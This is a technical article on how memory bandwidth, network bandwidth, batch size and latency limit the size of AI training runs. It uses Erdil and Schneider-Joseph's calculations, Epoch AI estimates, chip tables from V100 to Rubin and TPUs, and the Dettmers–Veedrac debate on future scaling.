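Mixture-of-experts models allow one more split. Each chip holds some of the experts in a layer, and a token's activations travel to whichever chip holds the expert that the router picked. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that every token uses one expert per layer and that the router spreads tokens evenly and at random. The next expert is then on a different chip with probability (N − 1)/N, and the traffic is

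2 × b × d × (L − 1) × (N − 1)/N words

With two groups of experts, half of the tokens' moves between layers cross the network, and with 64 groups, 98% do. Beyond that the traffic hardly grows, because a token can move at most once between layers. A single transfer can take a token to both its next expert and its next pipeline stage, so pipelining adds almost no traffic to a model already split by expert.

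Many real models send each token to several experts and combine their outputs. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a chip sends copies of a token's activations to the chips that hold its experts, then adds up the results they send back. With k experts per token, that takes up to 2k trips per layer, where the simplified model counts one.

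Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, before optimization, this traffic typically takes 20% to 60% of training time. For DeepSeek-V3 with 64 groups of experts, it took about 20% when all the chips were in one scale-up system and 40% to 60% when they were spread over several servers. Software can recover some of this time. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) reports that matching the exchange to the layout of the network raised throughput by about 15% with 16 groups. Still, the assumption that expert traffic takes little time looks like one of the more optimistic parts of the calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph deliberately chose optimistic assumptions because they were looking for upper limits.

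| Split | Each chip holds | It sends | When | Words per step, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A copy of the model, or its part of one | Gradients | Once per step | 2P(N − 1) |
| Tensor | A tile of each matrix | Partial sums | In every layer, both passes | About 8bL√(dfN) for large N |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Activations and their gradients | Between stages, both passes | 2bd(iN − 1) |
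| Expert | Some of each layer's experts | Activations and their gradients | Between most layers, both passes | 2bd(L − 1)(N − 1)/N |

### Why developers combine the splits

A matrix multiplication can be pictured as a block of arithmetic whose sides are the matrix's height, its width and the number of tokens. Each chip gets a smaller block cut from it. The volume of that block is the amount of arithmetic the chip does, and its surface area is proportional to the data the chip moves. For a block of 64 units, the three faces that meet at a corner have a combined area of 48 if the block is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube and 129 if it is a 1 × 1 × 64 rod. Cutting along all three sides therefore moves less data than cutting along one.

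The same reasoning extends to layers. For a dense model trained with x copies, y pipeline stages and z chips per layer, the traffic on a large cluster is roughly

A × x + B × y + C × √z

where x × y × z is the number of chips, and A, B and C depend only on the model and the batch. In the cheapest arrangement, raising any of the three counts by 1% must add the same amount of traffic. If it didn't, the developer could save by using more of one split and less of another. One percent more copies adds 1% of A × x, and one percent more stages adds 1% of B × y. One percent more chips per layer adds only half a percent of C × √z, because of the square root. So A × x, B × y and half of C × √z must be equal.

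If x doubles, y must double and z must quadruple, which takes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 times as many chips. The number of copies and the number of stages therefore grow as the fourth root of the chip count, and the number of chips per layer grows as its square root. With 16 times the chips, total traffic only doubles, whereas it would grow 16-fold if the developer added only copies and fourfold with only more chips per layer. Even with the best combination, however, each chip does a sixteenth of the arithmetic but moves an eighth of the data, so the data moved per unit of arithmetic doubles.

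This result gives every word sent the same weight and ignores idle time, delays and the speed of each chip's own memory. It also applies only to large clusters. In the GPT-3 example, sharing each layer between two chips adds as much traffic as going from 42 copies to 84, so a small cluster would not use tensor parallelism if minimizing traffic were the only goal. Developers use it anyway, because links inside a server are fast and the other splits divide the batch, which is limited in size. In simulations, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that when the network is the bottleneck, pipelines do best at small scales and tensor parallelism at large ones. When delays are the bottleneck, data parallelism does best, because it incurs the delay only twice per step.

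Experiments support combining these forms of parallelism. Narayanan and colleagues tried different mixes of tensor and pipeline parallelism for a model with 162 billion parameters on 64 chips. Training was fastest with eight chips per layer, the number in a server, and the worst mixes were about half as fast. They also compared their combination with data parallelism alone on a GPT-3-sized model, splitting the parameters among chips in the latter case so that the model would fit. On 384 chips, the combination ran at 153 trillion operations a second per chip and data parallelism alone at 144. On 1,536 chips, with the same batch size, the combination ran at 141 and data parallelism alone at 44. For a model with a trillion parameters, they used 3,072 chips, with eight chips per layer, 64 pipeline stages and six copies of the model.

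All of these methods depend on the two dimensions of the matrices, d and f, and the batch size, b. Because layers and training steps still have to run one after another, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph compare the compute a larger model needs with d × f × b, which measures how much work chips can do in parallel. Under their default assumptions about how models and batches grow, a thousandfold increase in a dense model's training compute raises that product only about 40-fold, and the limits they calculate follow from that gap.

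## Calculated limits from memory bandwidth, batch size and latency

Larger runs add arithmetic faster than they add work that chips can do in parallel, so a developer with a fixed deadline has to cut the work into smaller pieces. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how small the pieces can get before the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. They set a three-month deadline for every run and wrote a program that tries every combination of the four splits and picks the fastest. They counted a run as efficient if its chips reach at least 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain alone.

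| Limit on a three-month run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, V100 chips, dense model | 3 × 10^27 | 10,000 | 6 |
| Efficient, A100 chips, dense model | 3 × 10^28 | 100,000 | 60 |
| Efficient, H100 chips, dense model | 2 × 10^28 | 64,000 | 40 |
| Efficient, H100 chips, sparse model | 7 × 10^28 | 220,000 | 140 |
| Absolute, dense model | 2 × 10^31 | 64 million | 40,000 |

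Grok 4's training run, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest in Epoch AI's records. If the guess of 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 is right, the figures in the last column should be halved.

If Perez's forecast means 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, the run would use about a tenth of the V100's limit, so by this calculation the chips that trained GPT-3 could have done it without much waiting. If it means 1,000 times the parameters, a dense model with 175 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens for each, would need about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. That is 180 times the H100's efficient limit and about a fifth of the absolute limit. According to Epoch AI's summary of the calculation, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the largest dense model within the efficient limit has around 15 trillion parameters, or 85 times as many as GPT-3.

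### Memory bandwidth

An H100 can do about 10^15 multiply-accumulates a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Each is one multiplication and one addition, so it counts as 2 FLOP. The chip's main memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), can deliver 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. The chip therefore has to do about 299 multiply-accumulates for every byte it moves, or it will sit idle.

Suppose it multiplies a matrix with X rows and Y columns by one with Y rows and Z columns. That takes X × Y × Z multiply-accumulates. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves XY + YZ + XZ numbers, each one byte long. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the bytes moved per multiply-accumulate, and the chip can keep up only if

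1/X + 1/Y + 1/Z ≤ 1/299

For square matrices, this means sides of about 900. Matrices with sides half as long need an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so the chip would spend twice as long moving data as calculating and could reach at most 50% utilization.

In training, two of the sides are the dimensions of the tile of parameters that the chip holds, and the third is the number of tokens it processes at once. All three tend to shrink as training runs grow. A dense model with ten times as many parameters needs 100 times the compute, and so 100 times as many chips to finish in the same three months. If the batch size stays the same, each step takes only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much per step.

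Pipelining divides the batch further, because a schedule without idle time needs about two microbatches per stage. A copy of the model with 100 stages therefore has to split its share of the batch into about 200 microbatches, and the chips normally have to reload their parameters from main memory for each one.

Very large clusters can get around this. Each chip has a small amount of much faster memory, called SRAM, on the processor itself. If enough chips share one copy of the model, all the parameters and their gradients fit in SRAM, and the slices can shrink to around 16 tokens before the chips start waiting.

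### Network bandwidth

When several chips share a matrix, each has to receive partial sums from the others. Suppose a chip holds a tile of parameters with sides of length s and processes n tokens at a time. For each block of the model it does 6 × s² × n multiply-accumulates over the forward and backward passes, and it receives about 8 × s × n words. If it can do C multiply-accumulates and receive B words a second, the two take equally long when

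s = 4C / 3B

The number of tokens cancels out, so smaller tiles leave the chip waiting for the network however many tokens it handles at once.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply this to a server of eight chips, treating it as one large chip because the links between servers are the slowest. A server of H100s does 3.96 × 10^15 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second and receives 2 × 10^11 words a second, so it needs tiles with sides of about 26,400. GPT-3's matrices, at 12,288 by 49,152, have fewer parameters than one such tile, so the network would slow down several H100 servers sharing one of GPT-3's layers.

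The memory limit has a similar form. For every slice of tokens, the server has to read its stored gradients from main memory, add to them and write them back. If main memory moves M words a second in each direction, each slice needs at least n = C/M tokens, or 591 for the H100 server.

The smallest usable tile and slice determine how many servers can work efficiently on a dense model. With a batch of b tokens and L blocks, there can be b / (2Ln) copies of the model, each with L pipeline stages and d × f / s² tiles per matrix, where d and f are the matrix's sides. Multiplying these three numbers gives the number of servers, and multiplying that by C and by the length of the run, t, gives the arithmetic they can do. The model's own needs grow with the square of its parameter count. Setting the two equal gives

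largest efficient run ≈ (1/480) × [(b/L) × C × t / (s² × n)]² FLOP

For a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and three months of training, the H100 server's limit is 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, which would require about 2.5 million H100s. The full simulation gives nearly the same limit, but it shares most of the assumptions, so the agreement is mainly a check on the algebra.

The limit marks where efficiency starts to fall. A developer willing to waste hardware can exceed it, because adding chips still speeds up the run when bandwidth is the bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization would typically fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. If it fell with the fourth root, 16 times as many chips would run at half the utilization and do eight times as much work.

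### Why the H100's limit is lower than the A100's

Since s and n both depend on C, the formula can be rewritten in terms of the hardware alone. The largest efficient run grows with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, and shrinks with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed without changing its network or memory bandwidth therefore cuts the limit by a factor of 16.

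A server of H100s does 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second as one of A100s, but has only twice the network bandwidth and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. By the formula, the H100's limit is 2^4 × 2.2^2 / 3.2^4, or 0.74, times the A100's.

The H100 is still the better chip, because a run would finish sooner on the same number of H100s. The efficient limit only marks the point where a chip's arithmetic units start to idle, and faster units reach that point earlier. Reaching the A100's limit would also take far more chips, about 12 million at full speed. With exponents this high, small errors in the inputs could easily reverse the order of the two chips. The underlying trend, that arithmetic speed improved faster than bandwidth between these generations, is more reliable.

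### The critical batch size

A larger batch lets a developer use more copies of the model and longer pipelines without dividing the work into such small pieces. But beyond the critical batch size, the extra tokens do little to improve each step.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all text, and its random error shrinks as the batch grows. With a small batch, the error dominates, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch costs twice as much compute for almost no gain. Their formula for the progress in one step is

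ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

where ΔL is the fall in loss, B is the batch size, ΔL_max is the fall with an infinitely large batch, and B_noise is the noise scale. In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A batch equal to the noise scale makes half the maximum progress, and one ten times larger makes 91%.

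A larger batch size reduces the number of steps needed to train a model but increases the number of tokens. Training with batch size B needs 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum number of tokens and 1 + B_crit/B times the minimum number of steps, where B_crit is the critical batch size. At B_crit, the run uses twice the minimum of each.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and the video game Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. They acknowledged that the derivation makes many unfounded assumptions. One is that training uses plain gradient descent, whereas developers mostly train large language models with Adam.

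Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this theory to predict how batch size grows with compute. As a model approaches the best possible predictor, the difference between them shrinks, so finding the direction of improvement takes more text. They infer that the critical batch size grows in inverse proportion to the avoidable loss. Under the 2022 scaling law, the avoidable loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so the critical batch size should grow roughly as the sixth root of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute then allows a batch only 3.2 times larger.

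DeepSeek's researchers found that the best batch size grows much faster, as compute to the power 0.33, or almost tenfold for a thousandfold increase in compute. Using their law in the simulation raises the H100's efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The effect is this large because the limit grows with the square of b/L. A larger run can use a larger batch, which raises the limit and allows a still larger run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this scenario rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were trained on more text than the 2022 law recommends.

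In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and separated the effect of model size on critical batch size from that of the amount of training text. They defined critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish's group, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more tokens than perfect scaling would. It barely changed when they enlarged the model and kept the text at 3.07 billion tokens. When they kept the model at 302 million parameters and gave it more text, it grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.47.

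*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) used a different network, training text and method of tuning the optimizer, and also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens and hardly depends on model size. It notes that the batch size with the lowest loss is smaller than the critical one. DeepSeek's law was fitted to the lowest loss, and over a range of modern model sizes its recommendations generally fall between the two. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) uses a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of steps, and its best batch size also grows with the amount of text, as tokens to the power 0.57. One of the fits puts the unavoidable loss at about zero, which cannot be right for real text, so the formula's account of model size is doubtful.

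The table compares these laws for dense models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so that tokens grow with the square root of compute.

| Law | Batch size it describes | Growth for 1,000 times the compute | Batch for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's default | Critical | 3 times | 27 million tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical | 5 times | 110 to 140 million tokens |
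| Schaipp | Lowest loss | 7 times | 100 million tokens |
| DeepSeek | Lowest loss | 10 times | 530 million tokens |

Epoch AI reports that under the batch-size law from Zhang and colleagues, efficiency instead starts to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 10 million times GPT-3's compute and 6,000 times Grok 4's. A dense model trained with that much compute would have about 160 trillion parameters, just short of Perez's 175 trillion. Whether bandwidth rules out his dense model therefore depends heavily on the exponent in the batch-size law.

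The default exponent of 1/6 now looks too low, because two independent groups measured faster growth. But the experiments of Zhang and colleagues used at most about 25 billion tokens, and a dense run of 3 × 10^30 FLOP would use over 100,000 times as many. No one knows whether a power law fitted at the smaller scale holds at the larger one.

Direct measurements during training also suggest that the default is low. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints saved at various points. They trained from each checkpoint for 2 billion tokens at a range of batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that raised the loss by no more than 0.01. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million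 tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's default formula gives only 2 to 3 million tokens for runs of that size.

The noise scale, measured on the same models, was several orders of magnitude too low, which weakens the theory behind the default. If the critical batch size levels off in larger runs too, it may not keep growing with the square root of the amount of text. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether their curve fits that square-root law. They also chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily, and it is not small compared with the 0.14 to 0.22 that the scaling laws predict from a thousandfold increase in compute.

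Their results suggest that developers can save steps by starting with small batches, since the critical batch size starts low, and doubling their size as training progresses. The group trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way in 43% fewer steps, with slightly better loss than the original run.

Changing the optimizer may also raise the critical batch size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, so its critical size was above 2 million. The law from Zhang and colleagues gives about 1 million for that much text. The experiment used one model and one token count, so it did not test how the critical size grows with the amount of training text.

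### The latency wall

Latency is the delay before even the smallest message arrives or the smallest calculation starts. A message between servers takes about 1 microsecond over InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, and an all-reduce among the eight chips in a server takes about 10 microseconds. The shortest matrix multiplication that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph could time on an A100 took 4.5 microseconds. They assume that one multiplication and the communication that follows it take at least 9 microseconds.

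These delays hardly matter in current runs. When the model Falcon-180B was trained, each matrix multiplication took about a millisecond. But the blocks of a model have to run in order, and so do the training steps. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each training step therefore has at least 480 multiplications in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, they take 4.3 milliseconds, even with unlimited chips.

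Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, long enough for 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 7.2 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 360 trillion parameters. Training this model takes 6 × (3.6 × 10^14) × (7.2 × 10^15), or about 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 2 × 10^31. A dense model of Perez's size would fit under this limit, but it would probably waste most of the hardware because each chip would perform so few operations.

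Latency limits a training run to a smaller size if the run must also keep its chips busy. In a full pipeline with 100 stages, each stage has to process at least 200 microbatches per step and do about six multiplications for each. That makes 1,200 sequential operations, compared with the minimum of 400 for a 100-block model. Each step takes at least three times as long, so the largest possible model has a third as many parameters and needs a ninth as much compute. Latency alone therefore limits efficient runs to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

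Epoch AI expects the latency wall to be the hardest limit to overcome. A developer can get around a shortage of bandwidth by buying more chips and links, but that does not shorten a sequence of operations. Latency has also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

### Faster links

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with improved hardware to see which changes would raise the efficient limit.

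| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers on an ordinary InfiniBand network | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both changes | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Delays cut tenfold, unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

Faster links between all the chips raise the dense limit 20-fold, to 1.3 million times GPT-3's compute and 800 times Grok 4's. Nvidia's SuperPOD system partly provides such links, joining 32 H100 servers at half the speed of the links inside each server. In the simple formula, that is enough to hold the parameters in SRAM, and latency becomes the limit at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Specialised networks therefore move the efficient limit to around 10^30 FLOP. A run of that size would cost more than a trillion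 dollars at 2024 rental prices, so cost could well become the limit before bandwidth does.

The two changes help far more together than separately, because fixing one bottleneck leaves the other in place. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that developers will get both. They think the tenfold cut in delays is perhaps the most that is possible without a major change in technology, and they expect better links and lower latency to extend efficient scaling by at most two orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks even one order of magnitude looks challenging, because memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency would all have to improve at once.

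### Shallower models, sparsity and less text

Making a model wider instead of deeper leaves fewer operations to run in sequence at each step and larger matrices to divide among chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that developers will keep adding layers at roughly the rate in DeepMind's 2022 experiments, where the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. In their default case, the added layers nearly cancel the growth of the batch. By their formula, keeping the model at 100 blocks would raise the H100's efficient limit to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP and the latency wall to about 10^35 FLOP.

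They consider this less plausible than faster growth in batch size, but there is little evidence on depth. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether their choice of depth was the best one. Kaplan and colleagues found that the ratio of width to depth made little difference, which is encouraging for wide models. But their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and being wide might hurt performance more in a model with trillions of parameters.

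The effect of sparsity is harder to predict. Each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens, so its matrix multiplications are smaller, and the efficient limit for a given batch falls in proportion to the sparsity factor. Larger batches could make up for this if sparse models can use them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the sparsity factor, which exactly offsets the loss in the simple formula. They had no experiments to support this and list it among the questions that need research.

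If they are right, Perez's parameter count is much closer to feasible for a sparse model than for a dense one. Under their rules, a model with 175 trillion total parameters would have a sparsity factor of about 27 and train on 20 tokens per total parameter. Training it would take about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is twice the H100's limit for sparse models but within the A100's limit of 2 × 10^29. With less text, at the 240 tokens per active parameter assumed earlier, training would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, just within the H100's limit too.

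A developer could also reduce the number of training steps by using less text than the scaling laws recommend. Halving the tokens per parameter only doubles the compute at which a run reaches the latency wall, and the model gets less benefit from each FLOP. Epoch AI does not consider this a plausible solution. Developers have instead been using more text per parameter, which lowers the latency wall by the same rule, although the extra text should allow somewhat larger batches.

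Second-order optimizers, which use information about how the gradient changes, might allow much larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think it is unclear whether they will ever be practical for the largest runs, because this information takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate reliably.

### How far to trust the estimates

Most of the simplifications make the limits look higher than they would be in practice. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out attention, send each token to a single expert, and assume that chips never fail and that the network always runs at its full rated speed. They largely ignore the network's layout and let most communication overlap with calculation. Nvidia's measurements of expert traffic suggest that the simplified treatment of experts makes a real difference.

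Some choices in the calculation make the limits too low. The batch-size exponent is probably one. Another is the length of the run, because both the bandwidth limit and the latency wall grow with the square of the time allowed. Extending a run from three months to six would quadruple both limits, and extending it to nine, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes sense, would raise them ninefold. At nine months, the H100's efficient limit for dense models would be nearly 2 × 10^29 FLOP with the same hardware and methods.

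The squares and fourth powers magnify errors in the inputs. A delay of 18 microseconds instead of 9 would cut the latency wall to a quarter, and 20% less usable network bandwidth than assumed would lower the bandwidth limit by more than half. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that their simple estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. An error that large matters a lot for the efficient limit, which is only 40 times Grok 4's compute. It matters less for a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which is 64 times smaller than the limit.

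In 2024 Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, when the largest known run had used about 5 × 10^25. That 400-fold increase would take closer to four years at the growth rate it used, four to five times a year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, they would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in late 2027. Developers will be using newer chips by then, and the limit will depend mostly on whether the bandwidth of those chips' links has grown as fast as their computing speed.

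## Hardware trends and simulations of larger models

For most of the history of computing, the bandwidth of memory and of links between chips has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) fitted trends to 20 years of server hardware. Peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and link bandwidth by 1.4. Over 20 years, these rates compound to increases of about 60,000 times in arithmetic speed, 100 times in memory bandwidth and 30 times in link bandwidth.

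Wulf and McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of the data it needs in its small, fast cache and fetches the rest from main memory. If the remaining 20% takes more than five cycles to arrive, main memory limits the processor's speed, and faster arithmetic no longer helps.

Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold increase in computing speed, which is part of the 60,000-fold gain. Shorter numbers also ease the bandwidth problem, because a link carries twice as many 16-bit numbers a second as 32-bit ones. The gap is therefore somewhat smaller than the trend suggests when bandwidth is measured in numbers moved instead of bytes.

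The previous section's limit on efficient runs falls steeply when arithmetic speed grows faster than bandwidth. If AI chips followed the 20-year rates, the limit would fall to about an eighth of its value every two years.

### AI chips since 2017

Nvidia's chips have done better than the 20-year trend. The table gives their peak ratings. The last column shows how many operations a chip must do for each number it reads from memory to stay busy. It adjusts for the length of the numbers, so Rubin's 4-bit rating is comparable with the 16-bit ratings of the others.

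| Chip | Year | Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Fast links per chip (TB a second) | Chips in a scale-up system | Operations per number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8 | 280 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 390 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 8 | 590 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 192 | 8 | 1.8 | 72 | 625 |
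| Rubin | 2026 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 288 | 22 | 3.6 | 72 | 795 |

The gap between compute and memory bandwidth is still widening, but more slowly. From the V100 to Rubin, the operations needed per number read from memory grew by about 26% every two years, mostly before the H100, compared with 88% in the 20-year trend. The links between chips have fallen further behind. A V100 had to do about 830 operations for each number that crossed its fast links, and a Rubin chip has to do about 4,900.

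A table in Stanford's *Hurdles on the road to AGI* shows a similar pattern for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A pod is the largest group of TPUs that Google connects with its fast links.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Operations per number read | Chips in a pod | What Google added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 16 | 0.6 | 150 | 256 | Stacked memory |
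| TPU v3 | 123 | 32 | 0.9 | 270 | 1,024 | Water cooling |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 32 | 1.2 | 450 | 4,096 | Optical links, support for sparsity |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 96 | 2.8 | 330 | 8,960 | Larger switch |
| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 192 | 7.4 | 625 | 9,216 | Chiplets, 8-bit arithmetic |

The TPU v5p needed fewer operations per number read from memory than its predecessor, so designers can narrow the gap by devoting more of a chip's resources to memory. Gholami and colleagues recommend giving up some peak speed to do this. Roadmaps suggest that Nvidia will keep adding memory bandwidth. BEP Research's newsletter article *The Memory Wars* puts Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, at 32 terabytes a second.

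For very large runs, the growth of the scale-up system, the group of chips joined by the fastest links, may matter more than any change to a single chip. *A Look Into Training Large Language Models on Next Generation Datacenters* (Gherghescu, Dumitru and colleagues, 2024) describes Nvidia's B200 rack, which holds 72 chips and costs about $3 million. Each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in the rack, but only 0.1 terabytes a second with the rest of the data centre.

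Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula treats a scale-up system as one large chip. Under it, the efficient limit grows with the square of the number of chips in the system, so going from 8 chips to 72 multiplies the limit by 81. With the B200's bandwidths and the same batch size and depth as in the H100 calculation, the limit for a three-month run is about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, compared with 2 × 10^28 for H100 servers.

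That estimate has almost no margin. By the same formula, the fast links keep up only if each chip holds a tile of parameters with sides of at least 3,700, and in this arrangement the tiles would have sides of about 3,900. A run that large would also need about 170 million B200s, so a developer would run out of money and chips long before reaching that size. Still, rack-sized systems seem to have moved the bandwidth limit much further away than faster links on each chip could have.

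### The argument over what new technology could add

In 2020 Dettmers thought there was room for only a further factor of 100, or up to 10,000 with better neural networks, because he expected chips to hit hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years". He also expected developers to switch to wafer-scale computing, which makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, but thought even that would not be enough.

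Veedrac, the user who had told Perez there was far more room to scale, agreed that bandwidth and communication were the difficulty, but attributed it to the technologies of the time rather than physical law. Solid-state drives holding 350 terabytes, enough for a model a thousand times GPT-3's size, would cost only about $40,000. But together they would deliver only 1 to 2 terabytes a second, about the memory bandwidth of a single A100. Veedrac listed several ways to close that gap.

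| Proposal in 2020 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stack memory chips and mount them beside the processor | All leading AI chips use this design. |
| Replace ordinary memory with denser, persistent kinds | No leading AI chip uses them as main memory, and Intel dropped its version, 3D XPoint, in 2022. |
| Build processors from several smaller chips (chiplets) | Google and Nvidia both do this. |
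| Use optical links and switches | Google has used them since the TPU v4. Nvidia still uses copper inside its racks. |
| Train sparse models | Large open models use a twentieth to a thirtieth of their parameters for each token. |

Stacked memory was already in use in 2017, but the amount on each chip has grown since 2020. Dettmers doubted that stacking could go far, because manufacturing was so unreliable that extra layers were barely worth making. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* confirms that stacked memory costs much more to produce than ordinary memory, but demand has stayed strong. A Rubin chip has seven times as much memory as the 2020 A100, so a model with 175 trillion parameters at two bytes each would fill about 1,200 Rubin chips instead of nearly 9,000 A100s.

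The proposals that succeeded improved how manufacturers package and connect existing kinds of chip. The one that failed, which could have raised capacity most, needed a new kind of memory. Veedrac thought a national project might reach a quintillion parameters, almost six million times GPT-3's count, within 15 years. Six years later, the largest informal guess at a trained model's size is 10 trillion parameters.

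In 2021 Veedrac worked out how a model of Perez's size might fit on a machine like Dojo, a supercomputer Tesla had announced. Dojo's design had 120 tiles of 25 chips, so each of GPT-3's 96 layers would take about one tile. A model with 1,000 times the parameters might have ten times the layers. On a machine with 100 times as many tiles, each layer would occupy about ten of them, and most data would move only between neighbouring tiles. Even if a signal took 10 microseconds to pass between layers, 1,000 layers would add only 10 milliseconds.

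That delay is trivial when using a model but significant when training one. A forward and a backward pass would take at least 20 milliseconds, so three months would hold at most 390 million steps. At 4 million tokens a step, the model would train on about nine tokens per parameter, less than half of what the 2022 scaling law recommends. Time for arithmetic would lengthen each step and reduce that number further. A larger batch would make up for some of the shortfall.

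Veedrac had a similar reply to Dettmers's point about the speed of light. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a computer as big as the moon could respond as fast as a brain. But it would be far too slow for training, since 480 sequential operations at 5 milliseconds each would make every step take 2.4 seconds. In three months it could process about 13 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model less than four times the size of GPT-3. Dettmers was right that distance matters, but in large runs today most of the delay comes from switches and software.

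Other readers pointed out that even if chips reach their performance limits, they can still get cheaper, because manufacturers keep lowering their costs with practice. Chips have also kept improving for longer than the couple of years Dettmers had expected. Between the A100 and the B200, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose eightfold and memory bandwidth fivefold. But the largest training runs so far have used roughly 1,000 to 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, which is still within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that his factors imply.

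### Dettmers's later case

Dettmers (2025) returned to the subject five years later in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He argues that moving data constrains progress, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), in which he debated Dan Fu of the AI cloud company Together AI. Much of his case rests on the von Neumann bottleneck. Ordinary computers keep memory and arithmetic units separate, so every number has to travel between them.

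Fu replies that developers badly underuse their existing chips, and that designing software and hardware together would bring the next tenfold gain (summarised in Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, 2025). Large runs already reach 30% to 50% of peak speed, so better use of these chips could at most double or triple their output. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from new hardware or from models that need less arithmetic, and Dettmers's argument is about whether hardware can still provide its share.

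The table of Nvidia chips supports him on one point. Part of the rise in peak speed comes from shorter numbers, and developers can shorten them only a few more times. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of four between the V100 and Rubin. Dettmers, who is known for methods of running models on short numbers, writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that he left the field in 2024 partly because that research had reached diminishing returns. Without the factor of four, Rubin's peak speed would still be about 70 times the V100's.

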